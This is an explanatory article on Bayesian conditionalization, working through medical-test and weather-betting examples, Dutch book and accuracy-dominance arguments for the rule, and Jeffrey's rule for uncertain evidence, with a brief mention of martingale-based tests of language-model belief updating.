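# Bayesian conditionalization and the problems it raises for reasoners with limited computation and uncertain logic

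## What does conditionalization tell a reasoner to do?

Bayesian conditionalization is a rule for revising degrees of belief. When a reasoner learns some evidence, her new probabilities should equal her previous probabilities conditional on that evidence. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British cleric whose essay on the doctrine of chances, published after his death, contained the core of the idea. Most philosophers who model belief with probabilities accept the rule as one of two basic norms. The other is that a person's probabilities at any one time should be consistent with one another. Statisticians use the same calculation to draw conclusions from data.

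The rule is short but very hard to follow exactly. A reasoner would need to have an opinion about every hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and to have worked out every logical consequence of her beliefs. No person or computer has done that. Much of the literature is therefore about what happens to the rule when a reasoner has limited time to compute, or is unsure of some piece of logic or mathematics.

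### Credences and the axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A proposition here is the set of possibilities in which it is true.

Take a patient who is about to have a test for some medical condition. One in a hundred people like her has it. The test flags 90% of those who have the condition, and it also flags 5% of those who do not. If she takes these frequencies as her credences, she has four possibilities to consider:

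- she has the condition and tests positive: 0.009
- she has the condition and tests negative: 0.001
- she is healthy and tests positive: 0.0495
- she is healthy and tests negative: 0.9405

The proposition that she has the condition is the set of the top two, so her credence in it is 0.01. Her credence that the test comes back positive is 0.009 + 0.0495 = 0.0585.

These numbers obey the axioms of probability, which Kolmogorov published in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives them as follows. No proposition has a probability below 0. The proposition that is true in every possibility has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Credences that obey the axioms are coherent. Coherence is a weak requirement, since the patient could start with credence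 0.5 that she has the condition and still be coherent, as long as her credence that she is healthy was also 0.5.

Conditional probability needs one more definition. The probability of H given E is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

The patient's conditional credence that she has the condition, given a positive result, is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 0.154. She holds this credence before she takes the test. It measures how confident she is that she has the condition, supposing the result is positive.

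### The rule

Conditionalization links that supposition to what she should believe once she has the result. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham formulates it as the rule that a subject who gets evidence E should have new credences equal to her old credences conditional on E. So when the patient reads that her result is positive, her credence that she has the condition should rise from 1% to 15.4%. The credence before the evidence is called the prior, and the credence after it is called the posterior.

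According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a reasoner who conditionalizes sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the other probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1.

| Possibility | Before the result | After zeroing | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, positive | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.154 |
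| Condition, negative | 0.0010 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.0495 | 0.0495 | 0.846 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.9405 | 0 | 0 |

The common factor here is 1 / 0.0585, about 17. Multiplying the probabilities of both surviving possibilities by this factor keeps their ratio at 2 to 11, as it was before the test. A positive result is true in both possibilities, so the result alone gives her no reason to favour either. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, calls the rule rigid because learning E sets E's probability to 1 and leaves every probability conditional on E unchanged.

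The 15.4% figure is much lower than many people expect from a test that catches 90% of cases. Out of 10,000 such patients, 100 have the condition and 90 of them test positive, while 9,900 are healthy and 495 of them test positive. Most positives come from healthy people because there are so many more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives a similar example, in which 3% of the population use heroin and a drug test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. A person who tests positive has only a 22.7% chance of being a user.

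The size of the factor depends on how surprising the evidence was. If the test flagged half of all healthy people, the patient would have expected a positive result with probability 0.504, the factor would be about 2, and her posterior would be only 1.8%. The *Bayesian Epistemology* entry uses the eclipse of 1919 to make the same point. General relativity entails that the Sun deflects light, so when Eddington's expeditions observed the deflection, the probability of every possibility in which the theory was true scaled up, and by a lot for anyone who had thought the deflection unlikely.

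### How the rule differs from Bayes' theorem

It is easy to confuse conditionalization with Bayes' theorem, since people usually use the theorem to get the number that the rule asks for. The theorem is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Bayes' theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of conditional probability. P(H and E) equals both P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H), so setting the two products equal and dividing by P(E) gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence assuming the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the theorem mathematically trivial but very valuable, because likelihoods are typically easier to find out, and less a matter of opinion, than the probabilities one wants. For example, a laboratory can measure how often a test flags people who have a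 condition, but the probability that a particular patient who tests positive has the condition also depends on how common it is among people like her.

But the theorem relates credences that a reasoner holds at a single time. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed this out in 1967, in the paper reprinted as *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1988). Moving from "my credence in H given E is 0.154" to "now that I have learned E, my credence in H should be 0.154" requires an assumption, not contained in the axioms, about how credences should change over time.

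Suppose the patient holds all the credences above on Monday, reads the positive result on Tuesday, and becomes 60% confident that she has the condition and 40% confident that she is healthy. Her credences are coherent on both days, so she has violated conditionalization but no axiom or theorem of probability. Wu (2026) similarly argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that Bayes' theorem is an identity among probabilities on a specified domain, and that we need a normative theory to determine when later credences ought to equal earlier conditional ones. Conditionalization therefore needs its own arguments, and its defenders have offered several, mostly about betting losses and accuracy.

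### A second test

Odds make repeated updating easier. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. In this form the whole update is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive result this is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The patient's odds go from 1:99 to 18:99, or 2:11, which is a probability of 15.4%, as before.

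She then takes a second test of the same quality, and it is also positive. Her old posterior serves as her new prior. The odds go from 2:11 to 36:11, which is a probability of 36/47, about 76.6%. A third positive result would raise the probability to 98.3%.

This assumes that the tests are independent given her true state of health, so a false positive on one doesn't make a false positive on the other more likely. This assumption may well be false in practice. If some harmless protein in her blood triggered the first test and would trigger the second every time, a healthy person who tested positive once would be likely to test positive again, and the second result's likelihood ratio would be much closer to 1. If the second test always repeats the first, she should stay at 15.4%.

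### Order, expectation and certainty

Suppose instead that the second test is negative. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so the patient's probability falls from 15.4% to 1.9%. Had the negative result come first, her probability would have fallen from 1% to 0.1% and then risen to 1.9%. The final probability is the same because multiplication gives the same product in any order. More generally, conditionalizing on one piece of evidence and then another yields the old credences conditional on both, and the set of possibilities consistent with both is the same whichever came first. A reasoner whose final opinion depends on the order in which she reads the same results is not conditionalizing, unless the order is itself evidence.

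A less obvious property concerns what she should expect before the test. With probability 0.0585 the result will be positive and her credence will rise to 15.4%. With probability 0.9415 it will be negative and her credence will fall to about 0.106%. The average of these posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01, exactly the credence she has already. This holds for any hypothesis and any set of possible results, since

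Σ P(H | e) × P(e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H),

where the sum runs over all the results e that might turn up. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give this derivation and explain why it should be so: if merely contemplating the possible results gave an analyst reason to shift, her original model must have been faulty or incomplete. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale, a term that describes a fair game.

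Metodiev and colleagues also work through an apparent exception, in which an analyst expects evidence that would raise her credence but should not raise it in advance. She starts out thinking it equally likely that a coin is fair and that it has some unknown bias, with every bias equally probable. After five tosses all come up heads, her credence in the unknown bias rises to 0.84, and she expects another head with probability 0.80. Another head would raise her credence to 0.90, while a tail would cut it to 0.60. The fall would be larger than the rise but is less likely, so they cancel exactly on average, and her expected credence after the next toss is still 0.84.

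LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the same property a different name and draws the practical consequence that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. If a positive test would raise the patient's credence, a negative one must lower it.

Researchers have recently used the martingale property to test language models, AI systems trained to predict text. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's prior belief predicts its changes of belief, and treats predictability as a sign of entrenchment. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the property to test whether a model's belief drifts systematically as the model conditions on its own earlier answers. *Martingale Score* describes the property as meaning that the prior alone should not allow one to predict the direction of an update, which is too strong if taken literally. The patient can predict with 94% confidence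 that her credence will go down slightly. The property requires only that the average change be zero, as the paper's formula does. A reasoner can also pass any test of this property without learning anything, because someone who ignores every test result and stays at 1% forever has an average change of zero too.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditionalization within some model if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle is roughly that a person's current credence in a proposition should equal her expected future credence in it. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, notes that the principle faces many apparent counterexamples as a norm for actual people. The patient's calculation avoids them because it assumes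 that she will conditionalize on the result. If she expected to panic at the letter, or to forget what it said, she would have no reason to match today's credence to the one she foresaw.

The last property is the most awkward, because it makes certainty permanent. Once she has conditionalized on a positive first result, her credence that the result was positive stays at 1 whatever she learns afterwards. Any possibility with credence zero also stays at zero, since multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. If the laboratory then calls to say that it mixed up the samples and hers was negative, the sensible response is to go back and start again. The rule gives her no way to do this, because conditionalizing on "my first result was negative" would mean dividing by zero. She could have been more careful and conditionalized only on "the letter reads 'positive'". The call could then lower her credence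 that the result was positive, but she would be permanently certain about what the letter says.

### Conditioning on everything learned

The rule gives a definite answer only if E is all of the evidence that the reasoner has received. Suppose both of the patient's tests came back positive. Then each of these propositions is true, and she has learned each of them:

| Proposition she conditionalizes on | Credence that she has the condition |
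|---|---|
| At least one of the two tests was positive | 9.3% |
| The first test was positive | 15.4% |
| Both tests were positive | 76.6% |

If a reasoner could pick which of the propositions she has learned to conditionalize on, she could, within limits, pick her conclusion. The requirement of total evidence prevents this. She must use the strongest proposition she has learned, the one that rules out the most possibilities, so she can't count only the tests whose results she likes. For example, a patient with one positive and one negative result who conditionalizes only on the positive one arrives at a probability of 15.4%, when her evidence supports 1.9%.

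Meacham points out that "the evidence" can mean either the newest item or everything received since some earlier time. The two readings give the same result for a reasoner who has always updated correctly, but different results after a mistake. If the patient wrongly jumped to 50% after her first positive result, updating that figure on the second positive gives 94.7%, while going back to her original credences and conditionalizing on both results gives 76.6%. The second answer looks better because it doesn't depend on the mistaken 50%.

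Conditionalization also presupposes everything that made the medical example easy. The patient had a prior, the 1% base rate, which conditionalization did not supply. She learned her results with certainty. Her list of possibilities was complete, so she could not later discover an explanation, such as a contaminated batch of tests, to which she had assigned no credence. She was certain of every logical truth, as the axioms require. By that standard, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit first, a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised and Hacking took up. The patient also had enough computing power, because two yes-or-no questions gave her only four numbers to track, while thirty would have given her more than a billion.

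## Why should a rational agent conditionalize?

David Lewis wrote the best-known argument for conditionalization in 1972 as a course handout, and Paul Teller published it the following year with Lewis's permission. Lewis argued that anyone who plans to update by some other rule will accept bets that together lose her money whatever happens. Later arguments appeal instead to accuracy, meaning how close an agent's credences are to the truth. These are good arguments for planning to conditionalize. It is less clear what they imply after the agent receives the evidence, or for an agent who might misread it.

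### Lewis's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee her a loss. The argument assumes that her credences fix the prices at which she will trade. If her credence in rain is 0.6, she will buy or sell for $0.60 a ticket worth $1 if it rains.

Suppose it is Thursday, and an agent has credence 0.5 that Friday's forecast will predict rain for Saturday (E). Her credence that it will rain on Saturday (H), given that the forecast predicts it, is 0.8. But she plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in rain if she hears that forecast. A bookie who knows all this can make three trades with her:

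1. On Thursday he sells her, for $0.80, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the forecast does not predict rain, the ticket is void and he returns her $0.80.
2. On Friday, if the forecast does predict rain, she sells him, for $0.60, a plain ticket that pays $1 if it rains.
3. Also on Thursday, they bet $0.10 at even odds on the forecast. She wins if it predicts rain.

The first two trades alone are not a Dutch book, because she loses money only if the forecast predicts rain. In that case, she has paid $0.80 and received $0.60, and the two tickets cancel, so she is down $0.20 whether or not it rains. If the forecast does not predict rain, she gets her money back and breaks even. The side bet makes a loss certain. She wins $0.10 on it if the forecast predicts rain, which reduces her $0.20 loss to $0.10, and loses $0.10 on it if the forecast does not, so she is down $0.10 either way.

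In general, the sure loss is P(E) times the gap between the conditional credence and the planned one, here 0.5 × 0.2. If she had planned a credence of 0.9, the bookie could still have guaranteed her a loss by swapping the roles of buyer and seller. She avoids a sure loss only by planning a credence of 0.8. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, credits Brian Skyrms with proving the converse in 1987, that nobody can construct such a book against a coherent agent who conditionalizes. The argument needs this converse because if every rule were open to a sure loss, that loss would be no reason to prefer conditionalization.

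An obvious response is that she could refuse to bet. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that a sensible agent would do so because she would foresee the losses. Rescorla (2022), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, thinks that Skyrms answered them convincingly. Lewis had a simpler reply available, because he did not think the problem was losing money. Lewis (1999), in *Why conditionalize?*, notes that a conditional bet always has the same outcome as a certain pair of ordinary bets. In the example, she could pay $0.40 for $1 if the forecast predicts rain and it rains, and another $0.40 for $0.80 if the forecast does not predict rain. The conditional bet also has the same outcome as a plan to wait for the forecast and buy a rain ticket on Friday if it predicts rain. The agent values the ticket at $0.80 when she thinks of it as a conditional bet, and at $0.60 when she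 thinks of it as part of her plan. She therefore assigns two values to the same transaction, which is inconsistent even if nobody offers her a bet.

Lewis eventually published the handout himself because some readers of Teller's article still wondered why the argument calls for conditionalizing on everything the agent has learned and nothing else. It does so because the bookie shares the agent's evidence and can bet on whatever she ignores. Suppose the patient from the previous section plans to count only the first of two positive tests. Her credence that she has the condition, given both results, is 0.766, but she plans to set it at 0.154. The bookie can sell her a conditional ticket at the higher price and buy one at the lower, so she loses about 61 cents whenever both tests come back positive.

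He also restricted the argument to an ideal subject who never mistakes her evidence. This matters a good deal, as will become clear below.

### Expected accuracy

Someone with no interest in betting may still want her credences to be accurate. Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions on how epistemic utility is measured, conditionalization is the unique update rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. Epistemic utility is the value of having given credences in a given state of the world, apart from any practical benefits they bring.

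The most familiar measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth value (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. On Thursday the agent can work out what score to expect from any Friday credence x in rain, supposing that the forecast predicts it:

0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x² = 0.16 + (x − 0.8)².

The expected score is lowest at x = 0.8, where it is 0.16. At the 0.6 she was planning, it is 0.20. So on Thursday she should expect her plan to leave her less accurate than 0.8 would.

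The general proof groups the possible states of the world by the evidence she would receive in each. Within each group, her old credences, rescaled to sum to 1, are her credences conditional on that evidence. The proof assumes that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others. So by her old credences, her conditional credences have the highest expected accuracy within each group, and the plan of adopting them has the highest expected accuracy overall.

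The argument depends on strict propriety. Suppose we measured inaccuracy by plain distance instead of squared distance. Then a Friday credence of 0.8 would have an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while a credence of 1 would have only 0.20, so the agent should plan to become certain of rain. Under this measure, she should also adopt extreme credences on Thursday, before she had learned anything, which is a fairly good reason to reject it. But someone who isn't already convinced that moderate credences can be rational will not find the argument compelling.

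Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, attribute a practical version of the same argument to Peter M. Brown, who showed in 1976 that planning to conditionalize maximizes expected utility whatever choice the agent will later face. Suppose that on Friday someone will offer her, for $0.70, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If her credence in rain is 0.8, she will buy the ticket, and on Thursday she expects this to gain her $0.10 if the forecast predicts rain. If her credence is 0.6, she will turn the ticket down and miss that expected gain. For any plan other than conditionalizing, there is some set of options like this where she expects the plan to earn her less than conditionalizing would.

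Pettigrew and Briggs object to arguments from expected value for several reasons. An act with a low expected value may be foolish, but it isn't inconsistent, and it sometimes turns out well, as when someone wins the lottery. Some decision theorists also reject the rule of maximizing expected value because they think it is rational to be more averse to risk than the rule allows. And the argument uses the agent's Thursday credences to judge her plans without explaining why those are the right credences to use.

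### Accuracy dominance

To avoid these problems, Pettigrew and Briggs look for a sure loss of accuracy, analogous to the sure loss of money. They assess the agent's prior and her plan as a pair by adding up the inaccuracy of the two. One pair strongly dominates another if it is more accurate in every state of the world. It weakly dominates the other if it is at least as accurate in every state and more accurate in some.

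For example, suppose that on Thursday the agent has credence 0.5 that the forecast will predict rain and credence 0.4 that it will predict rain and it will rain. She plans to have credence 0.6 in rain if the forecast predicts it. To keep the arithmetic short, we score only these three credences, and the third only if the forecast predicts rain. A rival has credences of 0.535, 0.348 and 0.65 instead. The rival conditionalizes, since 0.348 / 0.535 is about 0.65.

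| What happens | Agent's total Brier score | Rival's total Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast predicts rain, and it rains | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| Forecast predicts rain, and it stays dry | 0.770 | 0.760 |
| Forecast does not predict rain | 0.410 | 0.407 |

The rival does slightly better in every row, and the agent can know this on Thursday without relying on her credences about what will happen.

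The rival's conditional credence is 0.65, well below 0.8. If the agent kept her prior and only raised her planned credence to 0.8, she would score better if it rained but worse if it stayed dry, so the change would not dominate her current prior and plan. The dominance argument therefore shows that her prior and plan do not fit together, but not which of them she should change. Pettigrew and Briggs describe this as a wide-scope requirement to have a prior and a plan that match. Greaves and Wallace's argument supports a narrow-scope requirement that, given the prior you have, you plan to conditionalize on it.

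Pettigrew and Briggs made three claims in their theorem. First, every incoherent pair is at least weakly dominated by some coherent, conditionalizing pair. Second, every pair that does not conditionalize is strongly dominated by some coherent, conditionalizing pair. Third, no pair even weakly dominates a coherent, conditionalizing pair. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, shows that the third claim is false.

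His counterexample has three possible states, to which the agent gives credences of 0, 1/2 and 1/2. She will learn either that the first state is actual or that it isn't. If she learns that it is, she plans to become certain of the second state, which her evidence would rule out. Her plan still counts as conditionalizing, because the definition places no constraint on what she does after learning something to which she gave no credence. Suppose another plan differs only in making her certain of the first state when she learns that it is actual. The two plans are equally accurate in the other two states, but in the first state the new plan's Brier score, summed over all eight propositions, is 0 instead of 4, so it weakly dominates hers.

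This matters because the argument's normative premise condemns a pair only if it is strongly dominated by a pair that is not itself even weakly dominated. The argument therefore has to rule out the possibility that every pair that dominates a non-conditionalizing pair is itself weakly dominated. Nielsen offers two repairs. The first weakens the premise to require only that the dominating pair not be strongly dominated. The second, which seems better, keeps the premise and considers only plans on which the agent becomes certain of whatever she learns. Nielsen proves that coherent, conditionalizing pairs with such plans are not even weakly dominated, and that every pair that fails to conditionalize is strongly dominated by one of them, so the original conclusion survives. The error never affected agents who give some credence to every piece of evidence they might receive.

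### Does the plan bind her on Friday?

These arguments concern what the agent should plan on Thursday. Pettigrew and Briggs separate this plan version of the rule from the act version, which says that she should adopt her old conditional credences once she has learned the evidence. Suppose she plans on Thursday to have a credence of 0.8 in rain if the forecast predicts it, but on Friday she hears that forecast and ends up at 0.6. The bookie could not have prepared a Dutch book, because her plan on Thursday followed the rule and he had no way to know in which direction she would depart from it. And by Friday, if her new credences are coherent, she expects 0.6 to be more accurate than 0.8, because under a strictly proper measure of accuracy a coherent agent expects her current credences to be more accurate than any others.

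Bas van Fraassen argued that if someone commits herself in advance to a rule for changing her beliefs, that rule should be conditionalization. But he denied that rationality requires her to commit to any rule.

The Dutch book argument also fails to rule out leaving an update to chance. Rescorla (2022) points out that Lewis's proof covers only plans that settle on one response to each piece of evidence. Suppose an agent will toss a coin if the forecast predicts rain, and adopt a credence of 0.7 or 0.9 depending on how it lands. She will violate conditionalization either way. But Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, proves that an agent is safe from a sure loss as long as her present credences are a weighted average of the ones she might come to have. Her credences meet this condition if the coin is fair and its toss has nothing to do with the weather.

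One way to argue that the agent should follow her plan is to add a principle that Sarah Paul calls diachronic continence, which says that it is irrational to make a plan and then not follow it through, at least if nothing has happened that you failed to consider when you made it. Another is to change how the agent evaluates her options on Friday. She could keep the weights she gave the possibilities on Thursday but count only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. By that standard, the best credence in rain is 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* establishes the corresponding result for strictly proper measures in general. Richard Pettigrew, who proposed an argument of this kind with Hannes Leitgeb, later doubted it and then returned to it in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The argument's weak point is that it assumes Thursday's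 weights should still count on Friday, which is more or less what van Fraassen denies.

Pettigrew and Briggs think their argument supports a wide-scope version of the act rule, because it is better for a person to be more accurate over the course of her life. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* corrects this by pointing out that the agent holds her prior and her plan at the same time, so the theorem adds up the accuracy of two kinds of attitude, not her accuracy on two different days. Even Pettigrew and Briggs do not claim the narrow-scope act rule. They compare the agent to someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes her mind, and sells them to a friend at a small loss that afternoon. She would have had more money if she had done neither, but it was not irrational for her to change her mind.

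Diachronic continence is probably the best of these justifications, and it allows an exception when the agent discovers something she failed to consider. If she realizes on Friday that her 0.8 ignored the forecaster's record of false alarms, it would be odd to insist on 0.8. If the forecast is the only new thing she has noticed, it is hard to see what could justify moving to 0.6.

### The same argument for Reflection

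Critics of Lewis's argument say that something must be wrong with it, because the same form of argument also supports van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which they consider false. The exact version of that principle requires an agent's credence in H, supposing that her future credence in H will be r, to be r.

Suppose the agent is driving to a party and thinks there is an even chance that she will drink too much. If she does, she will be 90% confident at midnight that she is under the legal alcohol limit. Her present credence that she will be under the limit at midnight, given that she will be 90% confident of it then, is only 0.1. This seems sensible, but Reflection would require 0.9. David Christensen made the same point with an imaginary drug that convinces people they can fly. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* collects further cases in which someone expects misleading evidence or expects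 to handle her evidence badly.

Van Fraassen nevertheless had a Dutch book argument for Reflection, with trades that look just like Lewis's. The bookie buys from her now, for $0.10, a ticket that pays $1 if she is under the limit, valid only if she ends up 90% confident that she is. If she does, he sells her the same ticket without the condition at midnight for $0.90, which leaves her down $0.80. She also bets him $0.40 at even odds that she will end up 90% confident, so she loses $0.40 overall whether or not she does.

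Philosophers have tried in several ways to distinguish the Dutch book for conditionalization from van Fraassen's Dutch book for reflection. Briggs argued that some Dutch books reveal incoherence, while others reveal only that the agent doubts herself, which is often reasonable. Anna Mahtani argued that a genuine Dutch book should produce a loss even if one reinterprets the non-logical words in the sentences the agent bets on, and that van Fraassen's does not. Rescorla rejects this, arguing that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences.

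Rescorla's own diagnosis is that van Fraassen's bookie has to know exactly how confident the agent is at midnight. Suppose she is over the limit and 90% confident that she isn't, but the bookie misjudges her confidence and never offers the last ticket. If the bets are then settled by the facts, she keeps the $0.10 and wins the $0.40, for a gain of $0.50, so the loss is not guaranteed. Even a cleverer bookie couldn't guarantee a loss if she conditionalizes, because a version of Skyrms's converse theorem rules this out for every coherent agent who conditionalizes, including those who violate Reflection.

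This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully cover the drinker. If she were certain to end up 90% confident, the bookie could buy at $0.10 now and sell at $0.90 later without reading her mind. Rescorla's theorem applies to people who conditionalize, and she will not be doing so at midnight. Lewis's reading of Dutch books helps here. A sure loss is evidence of inconsistency only when the agent endorses all of the credences that produce it. The drinker does not endorse the worse opinion she predicts alcohol will give her, whereas the agent with the forecast endorses both her conditional credence of 0.8 and her plan to adopt 0.6.

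### Certainty about something false

Lewis's ideal subject becomes certain of E only if E is true, but real agents misread instruments and mishear forecasts, so they can become certain of something false. Pettigrew agrees with Rescorla that all four arguments (Lewis's, Brown's, Greaves and Wallace's, and the dominance argument) assume that this never happens. Without that assumption, the arguments establish the rule only for cases in which the agent's certainties are true.

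Suppose the agent and the bookie listen to the same crackling radio and may both be wrong about what the forecast was. To allow for this, Rescorla's improved Dutch book changes only the Friday trade. Whatever the two of them have come to believe, the bookie offers to buy a ticket that, like the Thursday one, is void if the forecast did not predict rain. The agent's fair price is $0.60 if she is certain that the forecast predicted rain. If she is certain that it didn't, she thinks the ticket is void and will sell it at any price.

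| Did the forecast predict rain? | What both are certain of | Result with Lewis's bets | Result with Rescorla's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It did | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Yes | It did not | +$0.30 if it rains, −$0.70 if not | −$0.10 |
| No | It did | −$0.50 if it rains, +$0.50 if not | −$0.10 |
| No | It did not | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

When both of them are mistaken, she can make money on Lewis's bets. She loses $0.10 on Rescorla's bets in every case, so the argument no longer depends on her certainties being true.

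Pettigrew reaches the same result by requiring that the agent's present credences be a weighted average of her possible future ones. If she will become certain either that the forecast predicted rain or that it didn't, each of these futures must have weight 0.5 to match her present credence of 0.5 in E. Her present credence that the forecast will predict rain and it will rain is 0.4. This credence will be 0 in the future where she is certain that the forecast didn't predict rain, so it must be 0.8 in the other. A planned credence of 0.6 would give an average of 0.3 rather than 0.4. The calculation doesn't require that what she becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew shows that an agent whose credences violate the averaging requirement is open to both a Dutch book and accuracy dominance, so the repair works for both arguments.

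McNamara and Zhang argue that Lewis also makes a hidden assumption, which shows up with indicative conditionals ("if the forecast predicted rain, it will rain"). People's intuitive credences in such sentences sometimes conflict with conditionalization, and McNamara and Zhang think these credences may not be open to a Dutch book. Separate problems arise when an agent loses memories, or when an experience shifts its credences without making it certain of anything.

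### Knowing what one has learned

Greaves and Wallace's theorem also assumes that agents are certain they will learn a proposition if and only if it is true. Schoenfield (2017) points this out in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, and dropping the assumption changes which rule maximizes expected accuracy. Her example is someone about to turn on the radio, who might learn that it is raining in Singapore. But it might also be raining there without the listener learning it.

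Suppose her credence is 0.1 that there is a storm in Singapore, 0.4 that there is light rain, and 0.5 that it is dry. The radio always mentions rain during a storm, mentions it a quarter of the time when the rain is light, and never when it is dry. She turns on the radio and learns that it is raining. If she conditionalizes on the proposition that it is raining, her credence in a storm rises to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If she conditionalizes on having learned that it is raining, it rises to 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The second answer is better because the radio is much more likely to mention rain during a storm than when the rain is light. Given that she hears about rain, her expected Brier score for the storm is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and 0.34 at 0.2.

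Schoenfield proves that, in general, the update rule that maximizes expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the proposition that one learned E when one learns E. This rule agrees with conditionalizing on E itself when the agent is certain that she will learn E exactly when E is true.

A defender of the ordinary rule could say that the agent has misdescribed her evidence, and that she really learned that the radio reported rain. Schoenfield answers that the radio might report rain while the agent hears only static. The defender could then say that the agent learned only about her own experience. But she can fail to notice a feature of her experience, such as a pause in the reporter's speech, and so not learn that her experience has it. To save the ordinary rule in every case, the defender would have to hold that a rational agent is certain in advance that she will learn only about her experience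 and will miss nothing she could have learned about it.

Aaron Bronfman objected to a similar rule on the grounds that some agents cannot follow it. Someone may learn something without being able to tell that she has learned it, and it seems unfair to judge her by a procedure she can't carry out. Schoenfield replies that ordinary conditionalization already makes such demands, because it requires the agent to be certain of everything her evidence entails. Adding "I learned that" to a proposition is easy by comparison. She also doubts that Bronfman's approach would rescue the ordinary rule, since agents differ in what they can carry out, and the best procedure within those limits would be messy.

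The only alternative she leaves is to deny that the rational update rule is the one that maximizes expected accuracy, which means giving up Greaves and Wallace's argument. Those who keep the argument must accept that an agent who learns something should be certain that she learned it. Many philosophers who doubt that knowing something always means knowing that one knows it will dislike this. The choice makes little difference for the patient waiting for a letter from the laboratory, as long as she is sure to read the letter correctly, but the radio listener has to take into account how the news reached her.

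## What if evidence is uncertain, forgotten or withdrawn?

Conditionalization makes an agent permanently certain of her evidence, which is a problem if she can make mistakes. Meacham describes someone who glimpses a moving shadow and becomes certain that there is a person behind her. She then turns round and sees that the shadow comes from a tree shaking in the wind. She ought to give up her certainty, but she cannot do so by conditionalizing.

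One could advise her to conditionalize on something safer, such as "something dark moved at the edge of my vision", just as the patient could have conditionalized only on what the letter said. People often can't follow this advice. Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, borrows an example from Diaconis and Zabell in which a listener knows she is about to hear a record of either Olivier or Gielgud reading Shakespeare, and gives each a credence of about 0.5. As soon as she hears the voice, her credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound caused the change, but she can't describe them, and she wouldn't recognize a correct description if someone else wrote it. So she has no sentence to conditionalize on, but she isn't being irrational. We recognize friends' faces and handwriting in the same way.

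### Jeffrey's rule

In 1965 Jeffrey proposed a rule that doesn't require certainty. An experience directly changes the reasoner's credences in some set of propositions E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Her credence in any other proposition H then follows:

P_new(H) = Σ P_old(H | Eᵢ) × P_new(Eᵢ).

His example is a gambler who thinks that a racehorse, Mudrunner, does very well on muddy courses. Suppose her credence that Mudrunner will win is 0.7 given mud and 0.2 given no mud, and her credence in mud is 0.4. She then sees a very cloudy sky, and her credence in mud rises to 0.8.

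| Possibility | Before looking up | After looking up |
|---|---|---|
| Mud, Mudrunner wins | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Mud, Mudrunner loses | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| No mud, Mudrunner wins | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| No mud, Mudrunner loses | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The credences in the two muddy possibilities double, and the other two fall to a third of what they were. Her credence in a win rises from 0.40 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. If she had become certain of mud, the formula would have given 0.7, the same as ordinary conditionalization, which is a special case of it. Because she isn't certain, she can change her mind. If the sun comes out and her credence in mud drops to 0.1, her credence in a win falls to 0.25.

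Jeffrey held that a reasoner need not be certain of any matter of fact, a view he later called radical probabilism. This contradicted the philosopher C. I. Lewis's claim that nothing can be probable unless something is certain.

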